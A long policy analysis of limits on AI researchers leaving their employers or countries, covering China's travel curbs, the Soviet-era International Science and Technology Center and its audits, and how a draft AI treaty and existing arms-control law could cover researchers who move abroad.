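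A much narrower rule might be defensible, such as one that lets a judge delay a researcher's departure for six months if the researcher knows a particular unreleased method, has accepted a job at a lab with no safety duties, and has refused to take paid leave instead. The restriction on relatives that Bloomberg reports would be far harder to defend, because a spouse or child usually knows no technical secrets and the restriction's obvious use is to pressure the researcher to come back.

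### Does keeping researchers at home make AI safer?

Supporters of restrictions can argue that few people would be affected, since perhaps a few hundred researchers could run the development of a frontier model. If one of them helped a reckless foreign lab build a system that escaped human control, no later fine or prison sentence would repair the damage. Nor could the state take back the methods the researcher had shared, the way it can order a company to withdraw a product. On this view, a few hundred people should accept some loss of liberty, in return for generous pay, to reduce a risk to everyone else.

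That argument justifies at most a short delay for a few people, and only if the home country has stricter rules than the destination. Like a non-compete, China's measures would also hold back a researcher who wanted to join a more careful lab. If every country with an AI industry did the same, each researcher would have to work under whatever safety rules her own government had chosen.

Restrictions can also reduce the supply of researchers they are meant to protect. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's September report, includes a warning that ambitious Chinese specialists may have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers. A student who expects to lose her freedom to travel once she becomes important has a reason to leave before then, or not to return if she is already in California.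 The Australian essay points out that Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, two weapons scientists who went back to China after 1949, were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution.

No public data yet show the size of this effect. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Beijing may therefore be trying to prevent a flow that was already shrinking. According to the article, the curbs are also likely to become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

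Scientific exchange would suffer too. Researchers learn things at conferences that never appear in papers, including how other labs test their models and which safety methods have failed. A Chinese researcher who needs approval for each trip may stop accepting invitations. Her foreign colleagues would then know less about safety work in China, while both governments say they want to talk about AI risks.

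Researchers who leave AI labs also take their knowledge to the organizations that check those labs. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Evaluators need staff who know how frontier labs train and test their models, and people can learn this almost only by working at one. An American permission rule with no exception for such moves would cut off foreign safety institutes as well as foreign competitors.

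Some researchers who left in 2026 used their freedom to warn the public. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter saying that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to move back to Britain. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and that several colleagues still there endorsed his concerns. Digital Journal's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), apparently about the same resignation, describes a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of endangering the public in a race to build self-improving AI.

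A dramatic resignation letter does not prove that a lab is unsafe, and its writer may be wrong. Coxon's criticism carries more weight because colleagues who still had jobs to lose endorsed it. Neither man had to cross a border to speak, so an exit restriction would not have silenced them directly. It would matter more to a researcher like Sharma, who wants to go home and might keep quiet if the government that reviews her travel also favours her employer.

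Researchers have influence even when they stay, because they could leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people. OpenAI researchers say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation, and its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. OpenAI says its policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology. It has also set limits on its staff, firing three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

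Most of that influence comes from researchers' ability to join a rival at home, which an exit restriction does not affect. The influence would be weaker in a country with only one or two strong labs, where the realistic alternative is abroad. Lawmakers could exempt moves to universities, safety institutes and public evaluators, and a protected channel for reporting to a regulator would preserve some warnings. But Sharma had no such job to go to, and an official deciding whether he could leave would have had to judge his plans before he had made them.

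## Did paying Soviet weapons scientists keep their knowledge from spreading?

The payments probably kept some knowledge from spreading, though nobody can show how much. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan paid tens of thousands of its scientists to do civilian research at home, so that poverty would not drive them to work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. Few of them are known to have sold their secrets, and in a survey, those with Western grants were about half as likely as others to say they would consider working in such a country. But most would probably have stayed anyway, and much of the money went to people with no weapons experience. A similar programme for AI researchers would cost more than a hundred times as much per person, even after adjusting for inflation, and would make most sense if governments had already halted the researchers'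 work.

### The fear of 1991 and 1992

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind thousands of nuclear weapons and the people who knew how to make them. State funding for Russian science then fell by 75 percent in three years, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Senior scientists' pay dropped below $50 a month, and the press predicted a mass exodus, as Schweitzer (2000) recalls in *Swords into Market Shares*. In 1993 he came across a leaflet in which a Hong Kong company claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear experts willing to work abroad for reasonable pay.

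The hardship lasted for years. PONARS Eurasia reports that Vladimir Nechai, director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in 1996 after his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months.

Western officials disagreed about how many people they needed to worry about. A common estimate in Washington was 500 people who could lead a weapons programme (200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemical and biological scientists). Schweitzer thought the number was about 60,000. He argued that most countries of concern already had leaders and were looking for specialists and engineers with practical experience, such as people who could make a device that sprays bacteria in breathable particles. The two estimates for AI differ in a similar way, with perhaps 150 people able to run a frontier project and about 5,000 doing the technical work.

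### How the Center worked

The best-known response was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia signed its founding agreement in November 1992, but the Russian parliament, then in a political fight with President Boris Yeltsin, refused to consider it. The Center opened in March 1994 under a provisional arrangement, with Schweitzer as its first executive director. A sister centre in Kyiv began funding projects in 1995.

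By March 2001 the Moscow centre had received $283 million for projects. The United States had provided about 45 percent, the European Union 35 percent and Japan 13 percent, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Russia supplied the building and local staff.

Scientists applied as a team through their research institute. Their government had to approve the proposal and certify their weapons expertise before the Center sent the proposal to the donors. In Washington, the State, Defense and Energy departments checked whether the project had scientific merit, fitted American policy or could help anyone build weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also usually wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team.

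There was never enough money for every good proposal. Before one board meeting in 2001, American officials reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met their criteria and funded 31.

The Center paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, so their institutes could not take a share. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. The Center paid institutes separately for overheads such as heating, up to a tenth of the project's cost. Center staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in private and compared their timesheets with the financial reports. The average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months (Alessi and Lehman, 1998, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*).

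*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball 2008) reports that by the end of 2007 the Center had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785 million. That is about $11,300 per participant over nearly 14 years, including equipment. Many participants were junior staff or had never worked on weapons.

### Why Russia left

President Dmitry Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the Center. Officials said it had done its job, since most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and Russia could again pay for its own science. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* adds that Russian security agencies had long complained about the Center's tax-free status and feared that the Center exposed the country to military and commercial spying.

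The fear of spying had some basis. The US Energy Department eventually defended one of its programmes partly by arguing that it helped Americans understand what was happening in Russia's nuclear complex, according to the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*. American agencies also did not coordinate their visits, so several groups would ask to see the same secret sites. Some Russians concluded that the visitors cared more about "nuclear tourism" than about creating jobs.

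Other critics thought Russia was giving away its technology too cheaply. Schweitzer cites an estimate that 8,000 Russian researchers were working on contracts for the US Defense and Energy departments in the mid-1990s. Because Russian institutes shared the expenses, these contracts cost Russia several hundred million dollars a year. Russian weapons plants had expected high-technology work from the Pentagon's conversion programme, but they often got American partners that made simple consumer goods.

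Russian scientists mostly wanted the Center to stay, but they had little political influence by then. The Center moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, in 2015 and now supports work on biological, chemical and nuclear safety around the world. Russia has since accused it of taking part in a biological weapons programme. The Center's *Fact Sheet* calls the charge false and points out that Russia approved the same biological projects while it was a member.

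### What 602 scientists said

The best attempt to measure the grants' effect is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist. The State Department paid for it to evaluate the Center. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes and university departments.

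They chose some respondents at random from the Center's lists of successful and unsuccessful applicants and the rest from staff who had never applied. They deliberately overrepresented applicants and later weighted the answers to correct for this.

The sample left out the people who caused the most concern. Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the interviewers into its institutes, so they surveyed "open" ones, which did civilian as well as military research. All of these institutes were near large cities and had received some money from the Center. The interviewers also replaced 130 of the scientists they had first selected because they were working abroad or somewhere distant, so the survey would also have missed anyone who had already moved to Iran.

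Ball and Gerber (2005) report in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that about one in five Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea). Among those who had received a Western grant, 12 percent would consider it, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing than others, but experience of weapons research made no difference.

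Ball told an audience at the Wilson Center in 2004 that the results showed "the programs work". The survey supports that conclusion only weakly, because saying you would consider a job is very different from taking it. A scientist might have been thinking of a civilian post at a university in Tehran, or might have changed her mind when a recruiter explained the work. Others may have hidden an interest in going. The interviewers said that the study would evaluate Western aid, so grant holders had a reason to give answers that would keep the money coming.

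The donors also did not award grants at random. People who applied for and won Western grants may already have had better prospects at home, or stronger ties to Europe and America, and so less interest in North Korea. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and other measured traits, but not for a general preference for the West. The bias could also make the grants look less effective than they were, since the United States tried to fund the scientists it thought most dangerous.

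Because the Center was short of money, American officials turned away 61 proposals in 2001 that met their standards. A better test would have compared the scientists behind those proposals with the ones who only just won funding, since the two groups would have been fairly similar. It could have tracked where the scientists went as well as what they said. The 25 percent figure combines unsuccessful applicants with people who never applied, so it can't provide this comparison.

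The survey allows a rough estimate of the most the grants could have achieved. If they caused the whole gap of 13 percentage points, and the same held for all 69,218 participants, the grants stopped about 9,000 people from considering such a move. That would work out to about $87,000 of the Center's spending per person. This looks cheap if even a few of them would have gone to build weapons, but nobody knows how many would have.

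### What the auditors found

GAO's 2001 review of State Department oversight found that the two science centres followed their own monitoring rules and acted when auditors discovered problems such as careless timesheets. But the rules had large gaps. The agreements did not let auditors check what scientists did outside their projects, and did not forbid the scientists to continue weapons research. Institutes received 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit.

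Most grant holders worked on the projects only part of the time. About 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, and nearly half of them did so for 50 days or fewer. At $22 a day, that half earned at most $1,100 each from the projects that year. Only about 3 percent of the scientists worked 200 days or more.

The United States had funded about 9,700 senior scientists by then, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. Four biological weapons institutes run by the Russian military had never submitted a proposal. The State Department agreed with the main findings, but said anecdotal evidence suggested that all donors together had reached about half of the senior scientists.

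GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a later and harsher review, covered a separate Energy Department programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which brought together Russian institutes, American laboratories and private companies. The review examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 projects. Of these people, 54 percent had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals. Fifteen percent of all participants, some of whom may also be in the first group, were born in 1970 or later and so were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

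Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A programme meant to move scientists out of weapons work may therefore have helped supply weapons institutes with a new generation of them. John Dingell, a senior Democrat in Congress, raised this concern at the time, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists*.

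The Energy Department accepted eight of the eleven recommendations but rejected the main one, which was to reassess whether the programme was still needed. The department said internal reviews in 2004 and 2006 had already justified the programme. GAO replied that those reviews had covered the department's wider efforts and were out of date. Officials at Livermore separately defended paying younger scientists, saying that older colleagues can pass weapons expertise on to them. That is a reasonable point about tacit knowledge, but it would justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute for as long as the institute exists.

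The 54 percent figure is uncertain. The auditors chose projects by judgement and could use only those with complete payment records, so the 97 they examined may not represent all 929. Some participants may also have had weapons experience that they did not declare, and three American laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade even asking about it. But institutes also had a reason to exaggerate their teams' weapons experience, since donors preferred teams with more weapons experts. Sharon Weiner of American University concludes in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) that at least half of the resources across the American programmes went to people with no relevant skills.

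### Would they have stayed anyway?

The predicted exodus did not happen, and the timing suggests that grants were not the main reason. American-funded projects at the two centres employed only 114 senior weapons scientists in 1994 and 333 in 1995. The number did not pass 5,000 until 1998. By then, thousands of others had lived through several years of tiny or unpaid salaries without going to Iran. Other donors were paying some of them, and the promise of help may have persuaded more to wait. Schweitzer recalls that almost everyone expected the crisis to last only a few years.

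Patriotism probably mattered a lot. In Gerber and Ball's survey, 71 percent agreed that scientists have a duty to serve Russia's interests, and 62 percent thought that those who do military work abroad harm the country. Many also had parents, children and a flat in Russia, which made it harder to emigrate. Being unable to support a family could push a scientist to leave, but only 26 percent agreed that feeding one's family comes before ethical concerns.

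Russia's security services also made leaving risky. Schweitzer thought few scientists at sensitive laboratories would respond to an unknown foreigner without official permission. He also suspected that the services might relax the rules if the price was high enough for officials in Moscow, in which case a grant to an individual scientist would have made little difference.

A scientist could give advice on a short trip or by email without emigrating, so the small number of known defections doesn't rule out many transfers of knowledge. In 1998 two American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former biological weapons institutes near Moscow, and heard of about half a dozen scientists who had travelled to Iran. The reported offers were $5,000 a month.

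The American programmes also could not reach scientists who had left their institutes, because they funded only people who still worked there. Vyacheslav Danilenko, for example, worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute for three decades, until 1989. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency said that a foreign expert had given Iran important technical help, and other sources identified Danilenko as that expert. He denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his Soviet work had not concerned nuclear weapons.

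A scientist who worked the Center's maximum of 220 days at $22 a day earned $4,840 a year, while the Iranian offer came to $60,000, so the grants can't have worked by outbidding Iran. The money could matter most to someone who wanted to stay in Russia and continue in science but could not afford to. A modest grant, a trip to a conference and some respect from foreign colleagues might well have been enough for that person. Schweitzer similarly writes in a later book, *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, that the Center's job was to reduce the incentive to sell secrets and that only the Russian government could police those secrets.

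The programme probably prevented some transfers at a low price, but patriotism, family ties and a strong security state also helped. Without them, the same grants might have achieved much less.

### What it would cost for AI

A government that wanted to copy the Center would first have to decide whose pay to match. The table assumes $1 million a year, the figure used earlier for the cost of paid leave, and $10 million for the most sought-after researchers. Some offers have been larger, such as the approximately $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered one young researcher in 2025.

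| Yearly payment per person | 150 people | 5,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4,840 (full-time grant from the Center in 2000) | $726,000 | $24 million |
| $1 million | $150 million | $5 billion |
| $10 million | $1.5 billion | $50 billion |

At $1 million each, paying 5,000 people for one year would cost about three times the $1.6 billion the Center says it has provided in its whole history. Paying 150 people would cost an eighth of what Discovery Loop raised in its first round. A government could easily afford to pay the smaller group, but it would have to identify its members, and the Soviet case suggests that a short initial list may leave out people with valuable practical skills.

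Today the larger problem is that AI researchers don't need the money. Soviet scientists had lost most of their income, so $22 a day made a great difference to them. AI researchers receive competing offers from several rich companies, and investors will fund those who want to leave. A government that tried to outbid these employers would push up pay across the industry. If it paid people to stay at the large labs, it would also cover part of those companies' wage bills, much as American grants helped keep Russian weapons institutes open.

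The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which cites the Center, would halt frontier research. Such a halt would make the two situations more alike, because thousands of specialists would lose their work at once and an employer outside the agreement might be the only one still willing to pay for their skills. Their pay in other legal jobs would be much lower, so a government would not have to match what they earn now. If it added $300,000 a year to what each of 5,000 people earned in medical software, robotics or safety research, the cost would be $1.5 billion a year. That is nearly as much as the Center has spent in total, but little compared with what the industry now spends on chips.

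Money might still not be enough to keep the most capable researchers. Many already own valuable shares, although a halt could wipe out much of that wealth. Some care more about building advanced AI than about being paid for it. The Center offered Russians a chance to keep doing science, and an AI version would need to offer interesting work and enough computing power to do it. But a project to test the safety of a powerful model can also teach people how to build one. GAO noticed a similar problem in biology, where reviewers found it hard to distinguish defensive research from offensive research.

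Loyalty would also be weaker among AI researchers. A Russian physicist who went to North Korea knew that most colleagues would see it as a betrayal, whereas an AI researcher who moves from San Francisco to Paris has only changed jobs. Many researchers at American labs are also foreign citizens, for whom leaving may mean going home. A widely supported halt might create some stigma against working for a country that ignored it, but a government could not count on this from the start.

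The audits suggest how an AI programme could do better. It should pay the person rather than the lab, and keep paying after a change of employer, so that it does not miss people like Danilenko. It could use company records to confirm what applicants had worked on, which Western officials could not do in Russia. Grants should be full time and forbid outside work on frontier models, since someone paid for 50 days a year has time to work for another employer. Limiting the programme to people who had worked on frontier models before the halt would avoid paying newcomers to learn the skills that governments wanted to contain.

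A similar program for AI researchers would also have to start much faster. Negotiations for the Center began in early 1992, and it made its first grants more than two years later. Most Soviet scientists waited, but an AI researcher who lost her job in a halt could have a foreign offer within days.

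## How could an AI treaty deal with researchers who change employers?

A treaty could ban dangerous work for everyone, instead of placing duties only on licensed firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does this and requires each member state to apply the ban to its citizens abroad. The most detailed draft of an AI treaty would ban some kinds of research and let inspectors interview researchers and track their employment. But the draft has no rule for citizens who move to a country outside the treaty. Governments could also misuse the power to monitor scientists so closely.

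### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids states to develop, make or use chemical weapons. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, each member state must also pass criminal laws that forbid every person and company on its territory to do anything the Convention forbids to states. It must extend those laws to its own nationals anywhere in the world, using a power called nationality jurisdiction.

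Applied to AI, these clauses would cover most of the moves that a duty on licensed firms misses. The ban covering people and companies at home would bind a spin-out from the day its founders started work, no matter how much it had spent. The clause on nationals would bind a citizen who joined an unlicensed firm or a government laboratory abroad, but not a foreign citizen who trained at an American lab and then went home, unless her country had also joined the treaty.

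An AI treaty would have to define the crime more carefully than a ban on nerve gas does, because many companies train large models legally and almost nobody has a lawful reason to make nerve gas. A licensing treaty could make it a crime to knowingly help with an unlicensed training run above a set size.

Many countries have been slow to pass the laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, tracks their progress each year. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 132 of the 193 members have criminal laws that fully cover their nationals abroad, and nine have laws that partly cover them. The number with full coverage was 122 in 2013, so at that pace the other 61 countries would need more than 70 years to reach it. Of those 61, 27 have reported no implementing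 law, and only nine of the 27 answered the latest request for information. Governments report these figures themselves, and nobody has tested how well the laws work.

An AI treaty could work despite slow progress in most countries, because most of the world's frontier researchers are citizens of a few countries. Enforcement would be harder, because a state can rarely arrest someone abroad without the host country's help. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq ingredients for mustard gas in the 1980s and later lived in Baghdad. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes under an older law, but only after he returned to the Netherlands in 2003.

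### Resolution 1540

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the UN Security Council can impose duties on every state. It did so in April 2004 with *Resolution 1540*, less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology. The resolution bars all states from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also enact and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring or transferring these weapons, and the laws must cover attempts and anyone who assists or finances the work. States must also control exports of related materials, including technology.

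The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which covers a single scientist or a firm with three employees. If the Council adopted a similar resolution on AI, a researcher who left a licensed lab would face a ban in whatever country she moved to, even if her home state had no law about its nationals abroad.

Under an AI version of Resolution 1540, a researcher could still work for a foreign government, because someone acting under a state's lawful authority is not a non-state actor. Resolution 1540 leaves state programmes to other treaties, so an AI version would need a separate rule for them, such as the Convention's clause on nationals.

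Carrying out the resolution has also taken a long time. Nearly 22 years after it was adopted, 185 states have sent a first report on their measures, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Council's work. A report does not prove that a law is effective. The committee in charge should have nine experts but had six in March 2026. The United States wants the committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants them under the committee's strict direction. The United States has also complained that one member's opposition kept the experts away from regional meetings. An AI resolution could run into the same disputes, and any of the five permanent members could veto it.

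### What the draft AI treaty would ban

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes well beyond licensing and would halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

Article VIII restricts research on much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that spread a run over many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. A technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a prohibited one, which they must prevent. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

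The article also forbids members from assisting prohibited research, and its examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The list is long because a project can spread across borders, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues want each state to be responsible for stopping its part.

Under **Article IX**, each member sets up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and penalises violations. It must also have a secure way for people to report a prohibited discovery that they made by accident. To check on one another, members could use three methods:

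- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, with the person's home state watching for misconduct.
- Inspectors could monitor these people's employment status.
- Auditors from the United States and China could work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI labs.

Employment monitoring resembles the reporting duty for former intelligence staff, except that the state would collect the information even if the researcher did not report it. The draft cites the Moscow science centre as a precedent, but that centre paid scientists for projects and had little information about their other work.

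### One researcher goes abroad

Suppose the draft treaty is in force. An American researcher works at a declared lab in California that now sells access only to older models. She resigns to join a ten-person firm in a country that has not signed the treaty.

| Step | Clause | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She works at the lab | Articles VIII and IX | Prohibited research is illegal there, and auditors may be on site |
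| She resigns | Article IX | Officials can record her new job and interview her |
| She starts work for the new firm by video from California | Article VIII | The United States must stop any prohibited research |
| She moves and does the same work abroad | None that binds her | The host country has no duty under the treaty |
| A former colleague in California sends her advice | Article VIII | The United States must stop the help |
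| The firm tries to buy AI chips from a member country | Article VI | The seller's government should normally refuse |
| The firm rents chips in a member country | Articles IV and VII | Inspectors monitor the chips, and larger runs need approval |
| A colleague reports the firm | Article X | Members protect the colleague and offer asylum |
| Members find credible evidence of a superintelligence project | Article XII | They can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or force |

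The draft treaty no longer directly covers an American researcher once she starts work abroad. It requires members to prevent prohibited research "within" their jurisdiction, and it has no equivalent of the Convention's clause on nationals. The United States could extend its own law to Americans abroad, but the draft would not require it to. The draft also does not let a state stop her from leaving, which would raise the problem of her right to leave.

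Adding a nationality clause would be simple. An American researcher who did prohibited work abroad would then risk prison if she returned to the United States or travelled to a country willing to extradite her, which might deter her from taking the job. A colleague from the host country could accept the same job without that risk.

A footnote in the draft suggests a broader solution, treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. Many countries let their courts try such crimes regardless of who commits them or where. That would cover the colleague too, but few governments seem likely to put machine-learning research in the same legal category as mass murder.

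The remaining clauses target the firm's supplies, which would make it hard to train a large model but do little to prevent a small experiment. The firm may already own eight H100s, enough to develop about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. The draft allows force only if it is necessary and proportionate, and bombing a rented office that holds eight chips would meet neither condition.

### How inspectors could check on people

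Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Many concern code or chips, but those that concern people need less new technology and could start sooner.

Whistleblowers come first among the methods for finding secret projects. Scher's model is the American securities regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Article X of the draft treaty forbids retaliation against informants and their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Under this article, OpenAI's old exit agreements could not have stopped anyone from reporting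 a breach of the treaty. The draft leaves out cash rewards because some governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

Whistleblowing should work best against large projects, where many people know the secret and at least one may be worried. It would work less well against a firm of three friends who all believe in what they are doing.

**Interviews** have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Interviewers could ask a researcher what she has worked on since the ban began and compare her answers with her colleagues' answers. Scher also suggests research into lie detection, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

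Even a fairly good test for lying would flag mostly innocent people if few researchers were breaking the rules. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 technical staff at leading labs are secretly breaking them, and a test detects 80 percent of liars but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. It would flag eight violators and 499 innocent researchers. Scher thinks weak signals could still prompt further investigation, but investigating about 500 people to find eight would be costly and would frighten many of the rest.

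**Intelligence on hiring** could reveal a project before it produces anything. Agencies could search financial records for signs that an organisation is recruiting researchers or renting chips. They could also look for researchers who have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. This clue would be weaker in AI because the leading labs already publish little.

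**Outreach** means telling researchers the rules, the penalties and how to report a violation. Scher does not count it as verification in the usual sense, but it is cheap and makes whistleblowing more likely. Declared organisations could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. An organisation determined to cheat could find five people willing to lie, but any of them could later inform on it.

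Most researchers would probably obey a ban without any of this. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. If 5,000 people do this research today, the equivalent of 50 to 500 would remain.

Scher considers a secret data centre the hardest problem. A hidden project could use it to test ideas and run AI models that do research. Once models are good enough at research, such a project would need chips but few experts, so interviews and employment records would not reveal it.

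Scher also warns that without safeguards, bad actors could use some of these methods for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to steal secrets. This risk is small for whistleblower channels, because people choose to use them, and much larger for monitoring software on a scientist's computer, because a government could use it to look for dissent.

### Three kinds of treaty

A treaty could require only that members license large developers. It could also limit chips and training runs or, like the draft, limit research as well.

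| Move | Licences only | Licences, chips and training runs | Licences, chips, training runs and research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another covered developer | Duties continue | Duties continue | Duties continue |
| Spin-out at home | No duties until it meets the trigger | Small experiments only, without approval | No prohibited research from the first day |
| Unlicensed firm abroad | Duties only if the host is a member and the firm meets the trigger | Same limits as at home in a member state; chips hard to buy elsewhere | Ban applies in a member state; elsewhere it needs a nationality clause |
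| State project | Usually none | Inspectors can check known data centres | Ban applies to member governments but is hard to verify |
| Acqui-hire | Depends on the hiring firm | Same limits whoever hires the team | Same ban whoever hires the team |

A licensing treaty would mainly help when researchers move between large companies in different member states, because those companies would have similar duties. It would not change how domestic law treats spin-outs. The treaty would work much better if it also made it a crime for individuals to help with an unlicensed training run, at least for runs big enough to need a licence.

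Limits on chips and training runs are the most effective way for a treaty to deal with researchers who change employers, because they apply whoever the researcher works for. Inspectors at a data centre only have to find the chips and learn what they are running, so they don't need to know whether a customer's founders came from OpenAI.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) shows how a treaty could work without restricting research. Members would locate AI chips, check that nobody was using them for a training run larger than the treaty allows, and test one another's models. Whistleblowers and interviews would support these checks. Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many such agreements even at short notice if they allowed enough access, but they list better algorithms as a core difficulty.

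Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also assumes a cap on training compute and concedes that it would not pause AI, because data and methods would keep improving. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research for this reason. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations could match one that uses 10²⁶ today. They also worry about new kinds of AI that need few chips, and about sudden jumps such as the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven on its own.

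The threefold rate would probably slow under a cap on chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could explain came from methods that work best at large scale, and researchers could no longer test such methods in large runs. The cap would therefore restrict some research indirectly, though nobody knows how much.

The draft also includes an option between a cap and a research ban, under which monitored training runs above 10²² operations may use only methods on an approved list. A departing researcher could invent a new method on eight chips at home, but she could not use it in a large run at any inspected data centre. This rule requires no surveillance of scientists. It would fail against secret data centres and against methods efficient enough to need only a few chips, so it suits a treaty meant to last several years better than one meant to last decades.

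### Surveillance and unclear boundaries

The obvious objection to the full draft is that governments would track scientists who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of it. They reply that superintelligence would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people, and that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries.

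This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon and think a treaty could stop it. It offers less to a Chinese or American researcher threatened by her own government. Letting her government's representatives sit in on interviews protects her from foreign officials, but it could keep her from telling those officials the truth. A private reporting channel with a promise of asylum would help her more.

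Researchers also might not know what the law forbids. Article VIII restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities", and a better way to train a medical model might significantly improve a general one too. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body answer questions and update the categories of restricted research, much as American officials decide what counts as a nuclear secret. Scher adds that labs could register research plans in advance, which would prevent most accidental violations.

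Advance approval seems to work well for organisations, but it is less adequate for an individual facing prison. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately, for up to 30 days, so a legal project could suddenly become a crime. Criminal penalties should apply only after researchers have had notice of a change and time to stop. Governments could also begin by regulating funding and publication, as Scher and colleagues suggest for domestic rules, and leave private experiments alone at first.

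### States that stay outside

Any country that refused to join the treaty could welcome researchers who wanted to continue work it prohibited. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country through security guarantees, access to chips or, if necessary, sanctions. That is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but a country with its own chip industry or a large existing stock would be harder to persuade. A UN Security Council resolution like 1540 could require even these countries to forbid private projects, but not government ones.

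Finke considers a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke would let members withdraw on four months' notice to stay ahead, rather than the twelve months the draft requires. Experienced researchers from member states would make such a country more dangerous, because they could tell it which methods to use while it was still building the data centre.

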